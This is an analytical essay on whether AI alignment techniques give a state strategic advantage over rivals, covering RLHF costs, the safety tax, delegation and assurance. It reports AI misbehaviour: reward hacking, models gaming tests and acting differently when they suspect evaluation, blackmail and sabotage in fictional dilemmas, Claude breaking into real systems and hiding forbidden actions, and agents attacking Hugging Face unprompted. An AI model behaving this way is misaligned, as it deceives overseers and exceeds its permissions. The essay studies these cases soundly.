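# Whether AI safety techniques confer strategic advantage in great-power competition

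## The claim and what would make it true

AI safety techniques are methods that make artificial intelligence systems aligned, predictable and resistant to misuse. They include ways of training and testing a model, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside it. The usual reason for working on them is to prevent accidents and abuse. In the past few years some analysts have offered governments another reason: a state whose AI systems reliably do what it intends will gain power over its rivals that it could not get from computing power alone. These analysts mainly have in mind the rivalry between the United States and China. Their claim conflicts with a common view in Washington that safety work slows a country down and so lets a rival that skips it win the race.

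### What alignment is, and how it fails

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the objectives its developer or operator intends, whether or not those objectives are good. A model that carries out a dictator's orders is aligned with the dictator. Some writers use the word more broadly, for AI whose effects on society are desirable, but the strategic claim depends on the narrow sense.

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why alignment is hard. An engineer can trace what ordinary software will do by reading its rules, but nobody writes the rules of a large AI model. Its developer trains it on a huge body of text until it predicts the next word well, which takes a great deal of compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). Post-training then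 shapes the model's behaviour and abilities. A growing part of post-training uses rewards. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score. When this training steers a model towards answers that people rate highly, researchers call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Withers and colleagues describe a robot arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using ratings from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle, and the raters approved. Scoring well by a shortcut that the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It also happens in frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The Foundation for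 American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* describes a case from 2026 in which an OpenAI model under test tried to get the answer key instead of doing the task.

The strategic argument depends on the difference between reward hacking and plain incompetence. More compute and a better model should help a system that fails because it is too weak, but if the system has learned the wrong objective, a better model may just pursue that objective more effectively. Withers and colleagues imagine a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets and gets better at finding them as its capability grows. Such a system may also pass its tests, because the learned objective and the intended one can produce the same behaviour until conditions change, as they do in war. So a state could outspend its rival on chips and still field systems that it would be foolish to rely on.

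### Who makes the claim

The Center for AI Policy made an early version of the claim in *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (August 2024). The group, which was promoting a bill to require outside evaluation of the most advanced models, compared a misaligned AI system to a missile that explodes on the launch pad. It argued that such a system is as likely to hurt its builders as their enemies, so it hardly matters if a rival builds one first. This implies that a country needs a minimum level of alignment for its AI to be worth owning. It does not follow that more alignment brings more power, or that the country would be ahead of a rival that had also reached the minimum.

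Judd Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a company that builds AI products for clients and does alignment research. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) presented alignment research as a source of competitive advantage. He listed ten recent papers in which techniques with some connection to alignment also improved performance, and conceded that not every technique would. A few months later, in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, Rosenblatt (2025) argued that RLHF had made an existing model useful enough to become ChatGPT, and that the nation that learns how to keep AI aligned will have superhuman systems working precisely for its interests.

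The strongest statement of the claim is *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?* (Rosenblatt and Berg, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal on 1 December 2025. Rosenblatt and Berg criticized the Pentagon for negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each without a comparable investment in making the systems steerable and secure. They argued that China had grasped that alignment research speeds up capability, and wrote that "whoever solves these technical problems builds more capable systems and wins the race."

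They give two different reasons for this. The first is that constraints can improve a design, as they did with the F-16 fighter. That example shows only that a constraint can help, and it would take experiments on models to find out whether alignment does. The second is that long autonomous missions need properties that researchers have barely begun to develop, such as objectives that stay stable over time and shutdown procedures that a system cannot bypass. These properties would expand what a military could safely use, even if the model were no more capable than before.

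Cameron Berg is a research director at AE Studio, so both writers work for a company that does alignment research. The first of their three recommendations is that the government pay for neglected alignment research, and Rosenblatt had written in February that scaling up AE Studio's own work of this kind needed wider support from government and industry. They may still be right, but their evidence about China needs checking, because Rosenblatt's description of one piece of it has changed. In June he described an $8.2 billion Chinese fund as money for research on controlling AI. In December he and Berg described a fund of the same size, from the same month, as an investment fund for the AI industry. If the later description is correct, the fund is evidence of industrial policy and says little about alignment. AE Studio has continued to make the argument, and its *Media & writing* page lists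 a July 2026 piece in the same newspaper, which it summarises as holding that winning the race and making AI safe are one problem.

Withers, Kim and Chiu made a more careful version of the claim in a March 2026 CNAS paper. They argue that as models become more capable, trust will replace capability as the limit on their use in national security, and the decisive edge will go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on". This version could hold even if alignment did not improve test scores. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also backs AI safety research, supported the paper, though CNAS states that it keeps editorial control.

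### The case for putting speed or chips first

In a memo of 9 January 2026 setting out the Pentagon's AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He wanted the forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He listed the country's asymmetric advantages as computing, model innovation, entrepreneurial dynamism, capital markets and operational data from two decades of combat, but did not include reliability.

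Hegseth's argument for this ranking is that the speed of learning is decisive. In his view, a force should give operators the systems, collect feedback within days, and update faster than the enemy can adapt. A force that does this will find many faults in its AI by using it, while one that waits for proof of reliability will learn more slowly. The argument is weaker for the kind of fault that Withers and colleagues describe, in which a system has learned an objective that looks right in every exercise and goes wrong only in unfamiliar conditions. Rapid feedback from exercises will not reveal that fault.

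The two sides are closer than the quotation suggests. Withers and colleagues call the department's urgency appropriate, and argue only that alignment will matter more as models improve, even to a military that tolerates risk. It is also somewhat unclear what Hegseth meant by "alignment". His memo doesn't define the term, and the lexicon of the department's AI office, which CNAS quotes in a footnote, ties it to human preferences or values. A commander could care little about those and still want systems that follow orders exactly. In the same memo, Hegseth demands models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, so he plainly wants systems available for his orders.

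Other American politicians put speed first too. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Hegseth's line beside Vice President JD Vance's warning about what China might do if America paused AI development to work on safety. But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Breaking Defense, warned that the unpredictability of advanced AI makes it hard to use in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme on interpretability and control under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

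A separate objection comes from Anthropic, which does a good deal of alignment research itself. In a May 2026 essay on the United States and China in 2028, the company called compute the most important ingredient in frontier models. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use those chips, so it has a stake in this claim. If the claim is correct, though, alignment could be vital for safety and still matter little to the balance of power.

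### From better AI to more power

Even if alignment gives a country better AI, that does not by itself give the country more power. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) considers the extreme case in which one of the two countries builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes argues that even AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state would have to apply it to particular tasks that are worth doing, and the AI would have to do them cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. Sometimes the conversion might not work at all.

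Stokes names five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects.

Alignment guards against the fourth item on this list, where a state could lose power through its own technology. It could also contribute to the economic and military mechanisms by making AI usable for work that an unreliable system would spoil, but those mechanisms depend on other inputs too. A ministry whose models follow instructions perfectly still has to reorganise its work around them, and it gains nothing from their reliability if the work was not worth doing.

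A further limit on military gains is the difficulty of turning force into political results. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that important constraints would remain even with weapons as dramatic as a fully disarming cyberattack. In a paper on international security, OpenAI argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The makers of the marine chronometer intended it for commercial navigation, but it let ships fix their longitude precisely and transformed naval warfare as well as trade. If alignment follows that pattern, its largest effect on national power may come through ordinary businesses that find AI dependable enough to use, and that effect would take time to appear.

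### Four conditions

For alignment to confer a strategic advantage, four things have to be true.

1. **Alignment adds useful power with compute held fixed.** Given two states with the same chips, the one with better alignment methods must get more out of them. Its models might do their tasks better, or it might be able to delegate more, which means giving a system access, authority and freedom to act without a person approving each step. If the gain disappears once compute is equal, the advantage was in the chips.

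2. **The state can direct that power.** Private companies build the frontier models. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, observes that both the ability to develop new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses sit mainly inside those companies. A model can be well aligned with its developer's objectives and refuse a general's request.

3. **The rival has less of it.** If Chinese systems serve Beijing as reliably as American systems serve Washington, both governments have better tools and neither has an edge over the other. Rosenblatt and Berg believe that China takes the matter more seriously than the United States does. On their account, the advantage could go to Beijing.

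4. **The rival cannot soon copy it.** America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out in arguing that competitors will replicate AGI too. Stokes even advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, advice that makes sense only if copying is feasible.

Each condition can hold to a degree, but if any one of them fails completely, there is no advantage. What counts as "soon" depends on how long the work that Stokes describes takes. If an army needs three years to rebuild its planning around more reliable AI, and its rival needs six months to copy the method behind it, the lead will be gone before the army can use it. If the army can use the improvement within a week, a six-month lead could be long enough to matter. In February 2026, the policy research institute RAND asked a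 similar question about when an early lead in AGI brings durable economic dominance and when it brings only a temporary gain.

### Relative gains and shared ones

A strategic advantage is a gain in one state's power relative to a rival. Much of what alignment offers is safety, which both states can gain at once. If both stop their missiles from exploding on the launch pad, both are safer, but the balance of power between them may not change. That safety would be an excellent reason to do alignment research, but it would not show that the research gives one state an advantage over the other.

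Competition between companies may spread the benefits of alignment to both sides. Rinehart's *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If the same pressure works on Chinese developers, the market will supply alignment to both sides, and a government will gain little advantage by promoting it. Withers and colleagues at CNAS accept that developers have commercial reasons to work on alignment, but expect them to underinvest while they compete for customers. In that case, a government that funded the missing research could gain an advantage for as long as it kept the results from spreading.

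A relative lead also does not protect a country from everything its rival builds. In a report on the risks of Chinese AI, summarised in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Daniel Remler argues that the worldwide spread of China's frontier systems threatens American security whatever advantage the United States holds. He wants policymakers to measure that danger in absolute terms.

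## Whether alignment work makes models more useful

If alignment made models better at their work, a state could gain power from it without buying more chips. Many safety researchers have worried about the opposite effect, the alignment tax, which is the capability, speed or money a developer loses by making a system safer. Rosenblatt argues that the tax is often negative, meaning safety work can make a model more useful. The best evidence for this is RLHF, the method that helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

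### RLHF and its exchange rate with compute

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever it receives. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments in the same style. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem by hiring about 40 contractors and training GPT-3 in three steps. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

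1. **Demonstrations.** The team collected about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by contractors, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

2. **Comparisons and a reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The gap between two scores stands for the odds that a person would choose one answer over the other. A gap of zero means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%.

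3. **Training against the reward model.** The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model so that its scores rose.

The third step invites reward hacking, because the model may find answers that the reward model scores highly and people would dislike. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the first-step model. In its final form, training maximised this quantity:

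*reward model's score − β × drift from the first-step model + γ × fit to the original training text*

β and γ set the weights of the second and third terms. The reward model was only a decent stand-in for a person. It predicted its own raters' choices about 72% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). When OpenAI gave the 175-billion-parameter model the same training as the smaller one, raters preferred it to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT models also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a supplied text.

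Ouyang and colleagues measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The first step in aligning the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60, for a total of 64.9, or 1.8% of the original training. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was at that time a better investment than training larger models.

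The two best-known figures come from different models, so together they do not show that good alignment substitutes for a hundredfold increase in model size. The small model won the comparison, but the 64.9 figure is the compute used to train the large one. It excludes the contractors' labour and the training of the reward model.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of RLHF, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. When the researchers put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, the large InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. So part of the gain came from drawing out abilities that GPT-3 already had. More than half of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Raters' preferences are a reasonable measure for those tasks, but a poor measure of whether a small model can match a large one on hard technical problems. On a test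 of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

The result supports the first condition for a strategic advantage. In 2022, a developer with RLHF could get far more out of its chips than one without it. But this was a one-time gain. The leading developers, including DeepSeek in China, now all use some form of RLHF, so it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others.

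OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm when training InstructGPT. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, the model produced more of it than GPT-3 did. The study is therefore strong evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but it provides little evidence of how much training a model to refuse instructions reduces its usefulness.

### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

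Rosenblatt illustrates the negative tax with the F-16. A group known as the Lightweight Fighter Mafia designed a light aircraft around a theory of how a plane should manage speed, altitude and agility in combat. Military leaders thought this naive, but the plane outperformed heavier fighters. Rosenblatt expects alignment to follow the same path, at first seeming an idealistic constraint and later becoming necessary to compete.

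The F-16 analogy is weaker for some alignment techniques than for others. The plane's designers made it light so that it would win fights, and their critics shared that goal but disagreed about how to achieve it. RLHF fits that pattern well, since OpenAI wanted a model that does what users ask. Refusal training is more like a lock on the plane's weapons, which may be wise but will not improve its performance. Rosenblatt also mentions that militaries worldwide adopted the F-16, so many air forces shared its benefits.

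Rosenblatt's further evidence is a list of ten papers. One way to test them is to ask whether each technique changes the objective that a model pursues, or just makes the model better at finding right answers. Four of the ten look like ordinary capability work:

- a method for having a model check its own steps on maths and common-sense questions
- training a model to criticise wrong solutions to maths problems
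- feedback on whether each step of a mathematical argument is correct
- a procedure in which a model repeatedly recombines and refines its answers to planning problems.

A developer with no interest in safety would want all of these techniques. The step-by-step feedback is arguably alignment, because it should discourage a model from reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, but the gain Rosenblatt reports for it is a better maths score.

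Two more papers are borderline. Shepherd is a small model from Meta that finds errors in other models' answers. RAG-Reward presents a large set of preference data for systems that look up documents, and uses it in RLHF to reduce made-up facts. Both make it easier to rely on a model's output, but they are also normal product improvements.

The remaining four are closer to alignment, but only one clearly shows a negative tax. Aligner, a small add-on that corrects another model's answers, made those answers more helpful as well as more honest and less harmful. A technique for steering a model through its internal activity gave people more precise control over it, which is useful but is not the same as greater ability. In another paper, RLHF produced a set of models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in different ways. Rosenblatt presents this as avoiding a sacrifice, yet he describes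 the models as Pareto-optimal, which means none can gain on one goal without losing on another.

The last paper, by Lin and colleagues, reduces the alignment tax by averaging a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which is evidence that the tax exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites the paper as finding that RLHF made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and notes that a slight loss remained after the remedies.

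AE Studio has since produced a better example of its own, in collaboration with Anthropic. A model that learns biology also learns things that would help someone make a biological weapon. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the model, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) may still extract it. A developer could train separate models on differently filtered data, but doing so at frontier scale would be prohibitively expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method called GRAM.

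GRAM adds small modules of extra neurons throughout the model, one set for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to predict the text. Training changes the module more often than the general parameters, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module and can be removed by deleting it.

In one experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four sensitive fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the module for a field removed the model's knowledge of it nearly as well as never training on that field, and further training on malicious data did not easily bring the knowledge back. General performance stayed close to that of an ordinary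 model. One GRAM run produced five versions of the model. Filtering the data instead would have taken five runs.

GRAM is a safety technique that changes what a model knows but not its objectives, so it is not alignment in the narrow sense. It also doesn't make the model more capable, since ordinary training would have given the same general ability and kept the virology knowledge as well. GRAM's advantage is over other ways of preventing misuse. A developer could give a vetted biodefence laboratory the full model and everyone else a version without the virology, with no loss to either in other subjects.

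The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its products and is unsure whether it ever will. According to AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has called the method promising for open-weight models. Developers of such models publish the learned parameters, so anyone can remove ordinary safeguards.

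### What safety training costs

OpenAI found an alignment tax in the InstructGPT study. After RLHF, its models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Increasing the penalty for drift did not fully solve the problem. Mixing in some of the original training text, which is the last term in the formula above, reversed most of these losses without making raters like the answers any less. The revised model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests, but beat it on the HellaSwag test. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low tax because a high one gives developers a reason to leave their models unaligned.

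More recent measurements concern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on such a model as the drop in its reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already measured such drops in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, for five passes on 1,000 examples of how to handle harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, DirectRefusal, in which each answer was a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the answers contained long chains of reasoning. They then tested the model on competition maths, other maths problems and doctoral-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

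| Stage of training | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 30.9 points and left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

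The drop in ability varied widely between models. On LIMO32B, another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered the science score by 8 points, while harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A DeepSeek model lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspect its drop was smaller because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what it would have written anyway.

These large losses come from a crude procedure. Five passes over 1,000 answers that each begin with the same brief thought may well teach a model to stop thinking as well as to refuse. The researchers also trained on safety examples alone, without the kind of mixing that had worked for OpenAI three years earlier. Their results show that careless safety training can greatly reduce a model's capability, but they are a poor guide to how much capability a leading developer loses.

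Later work has tried to reduce the loss of capability from safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* proposes training on examples of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. For each, it found a training method that improved scores on the relevant benchmarks without reducing the models' capabilities. Many specific faults may therefore already be fixable with almost no loss of capability.

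Stronger reasoning can accompany greater safety. Huawei researchers compared 32 models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), and the three that best resisted attacks were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The researchers credit the models' ability to reflect on a request before answering it. That may be right, but the models differ in many other ways. The researchers also warn that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may weaken safety. Huang and colleagues likewise found that harmful answers increased after reasoning training.

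Sometimes safety training leaves an ability intact but stops the model from using it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Suppressing a single internal feature associated with refusal raised it to 93%. This was a preliminary experiment on a small model that is now old, but it suggests that safety training can make a model less useful in ways that average scores can hide. A weapons inspector whose questions sound dangerous could get a wrong answer with no sign that the model was able to give the right one. An open refusal would be less useful than a right answer but much safer than an undetected wrong one.

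### Whether alignment carries over to new situations

A fix that leaves a model's capabilities intact is still of little use if the fault returns in situations that nobody tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this problem by placing Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, totalling 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

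The researchers got the same result from just 3 million tokens of quite different material. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice but has no decision of its own to make. The model trained on them also did better on a broader test of its behaviour. Much depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour rose back to 19%.

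Training on cases close to the test can make a model look better than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and it almost never chose blackmail when tested, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Claude's ten successful fixes should therefore be treated with caution, since each improved scores on the benchmarks it was designed to improve. A defence ministry that bought a model on its test scores could overestimate how well it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

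Kutasov and colleagues have used these methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and found that the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. They do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack. They measured models' behavior rather than their capabilities, so their results do not show that the methods make models more capable.

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey gave no failure rate, but mentioned cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Earlier, in July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of frontier models from several developers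 sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

These accounts are compatible, because good training can carry over to new situations but often does not. While the problem remains hard, one developer can be meaningfully better at it than another, which leaves some room for the claim that alignment work confers a strategic advantage. But the advantage would come from skill at making alignment generalise, which buyers would have trouble seeing in test scores.

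### What companies would do without a state policy

Training a model to follow instructions and stick to the facts makes it more useful, so companies have good reason to do it. Rosenblatt makes this point about RLHF, which he thinks the leading developers use because competition requires it. Refusal training makes a model less useful to anyone whose request it blocks, and if done badly, it also damages unrelated abilities. Mixing in old training data and averaging parameters reduce the usefulness lost to safety training, and GRAM may too. A company that wants safeguards anyway, for its reputation or to satisfy the law, would have reason to use these methods.

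This causes some difficulty for Rosenblatt's policy proposals. He wants the government to offer grants, computing credits and preferential contracts to firms that use the best alignment methods, and to reserve some computing capacity on federal land for alignment research that also improves capability. But most companies will adopt a method without a subsidy if it makes their models more useful. Subsidizing a method that makes models less useful may be justified for the sake of safety, but such a method is not evidence for a negative alignment tax.

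The case for public funding is stronger at the research stage. A company that tries an unusual idea bears the whole cost if it fails, while its competitors may share the benefit if it works. Roland and colleagues worked on GRAM without waiting for a commercial customer. The AI Alignment Foundation funded them, and Anthropic contributed computing power without knowing whether it would ever use the result. Companies do some of this research at their own expense, as Anthropic did with the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, but Anthropic takes more interest in alignment than most.

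A government that funded such research would also have to tell it apart from ordinary capability work. Four of Rosenblatt's ten examples would probably pass as alignment in a grant application, and paying for them would subsidise work that developers already compete to do.

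## What a state can hand over to AI it trusts

A state can get more from a model without improving it if its officials become willing to let the model do more. This reasoning underlies the CNAS forecast that trust will replace capability as the limit on AI in national security.

### From weak models to untrusted ones

Earlier models were too weak to analyse complex intelligence reliably or run a cyber operation alone, so it hardly mattered whether anyone trusted them. Agencies restricted them anyway. Under the usual restrictions, according to CNAS, a model that analyses intelligence has access to only part of the data, one that helps with planning cannot carry out its plans, and one that assists cyber operations works under human oversight in a sandbox, a closed computing environment. A state loses little by restricting a weak model, but it loses more as the model improves, because analysis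 gets better with more data and a skilled cyber agent is most effective on the open internet. Eventually a state could gain more by lifting a restriction than by buying a better model, provided it had grounds to trust the model it already owned.

Withers and colleagues think war is especially likely to expose misalignment. They describe an agent that researchers trained to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of an obstacle course. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand edge, because it had learned to go right. In war, an enemy will deliberately try to change the conditions. A military also sometimes wants its AI to use secrecy, deception and force, which commercial developers mostly train their models to avoid. So a model's good record in offices is only partial evidence of how it will behave in a military headquarters.

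### When delegation pays

A simple rule makes the argument more precise. Let G be the gain from delegating a task to an AI system, p the chance that the system fails seriously, and L the cost of a serious failure. Delegation pays when

*G > p × L*

or, put another way, when p is below G ÷ L. If the gain is 10 and a failure would cost 1,000, the threshold is 1%. With a 2% chance of failure, the expected loss is 20, so delegating leaves the state 10 worse off on average. With a 0.5% chance, the expected loss is 5 and the state comes out 5 ahead. Two states could therefore own equally capable models on identical chips, and only the one with the more reliable model should delegate. That would satisfy the first condition for a strategic advantage.

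Capability still matters in this rule because a more capable model raises G. If G rises from 10 to 30, the threshold rises to 3%, and a system that was too risky before becomes worth using. But the access that makes a capable model valuable also lets it do more damage, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, points out in its *Technical primer* (2026). If the better model triples G but needs access that makes L ten times as large, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.3%. The CNAS argument depends on something like this, where the possible losses grow faster than the gains.

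Better alignment has the most effect on whether a state can delegate tasks of intermediate risk, such as cyber operations and logistics, where a realistic improvement could make a system reliable enough to use. A state can delegate routine document translation even to a fairly unreliable model, because mistakes do little harm. At the other extreme, a mistaken nuclear launch could do so much harm that hardly any evidence would justify delegating the decision.

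People fail too, so the rule's G and p should measure the difference between the system and whoever would otherwise do the job. p × L is an average over many tries, so a government that might not survive one failure should demand a lower p than the rule implies.

The Patriot air defence system shows why a state may accept serious failures. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software caused it to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. Making the system more cautious about firing would not have prevented both kinds of failure. The United States still relies on Patriot because an incoming missile leaves little time to deliberate and having no defence is also dangerous. CNAS says such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, which worked fairly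 well for ordinary software but cannot reliably predict what a large AI model will do.

### How errors accumulate

Much of the military interest in AI is in long tasks, and a small failure rate per step can become a large one over a whole mission. If each step has a chance q of failure and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Even a model that fails only once in 1,000 steps on average has a 63% chance of failing at least once during a 1,000-step mission.

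| Failure rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To stay under the earlier example's 1% threshold on a 1,000-step mission, the system needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step. A tenfold improvement in reliability lets a state delegate missions about ten times as long at the same risk. This is probably the best argument that alignment could matter a great deal to military power, because an improvement too small to notice in a short conversation could be enough to let an agent work alone for a week.

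The arithmetic is too pessimistic for many ordinary errors, because a system can often notice and correct them. If a monitor catches nine in ten failures before they do harm, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per step becomes 1 in 10,000, and the chance of an uncaught failure in 1,000 steps drops from 63% to about 10%. A state can therefore gain as much from such a monitor as from a model ten times more reliable.

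The arithmetic may understate the risk from misalignment. An imperfect logistics program wastes some fuel here and there, but CNAS warns that a misaligned one may take many steps that all serve the same wrong objective, and may resist correction. These failures are not independent across steps or across copies of the same model. Running a hundred copies and comparing their answers therefore guards well against random errors but poorly against a wrong objective that all the copies have learned.

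### Why assurance decides

A commander never sees p, a system's true chance of failure. She has to rely on assurance, meaning evidence strong enough to justify using the system, and that evidence may not match how reliable the system is. A cautious state will not use a model with a true failure chance of 0.1% if tests show only that the chance is below 5%. Yet the same state may put a model in charge of something important because its test results happen to look excellent, even though its true chance of failure is 5%.

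Strong assurance that an AI system is reliable takes many trials. A system that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. So a tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 300,000 to be as confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, which is hard to arrange for a future war.

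Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. In some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often. A few hundred trials without misbehaviour may therefore be weak evidence of how such a model behaves outside trials.

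Even finding out what a model has already done can be difficult. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and discovered only in August that they contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This review found nothing else as serious. Most armies could not manage such a thorough search, and it still depended on the same family of models that was under investigation.

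A state can gain assurance about its AI through interpretability, testing and monitoring, as well as through better training. A state with slightly less aligned models but much better ways of checking them could therefore reasonably give them more authority than the state with the best-aligned models could give its own.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days.

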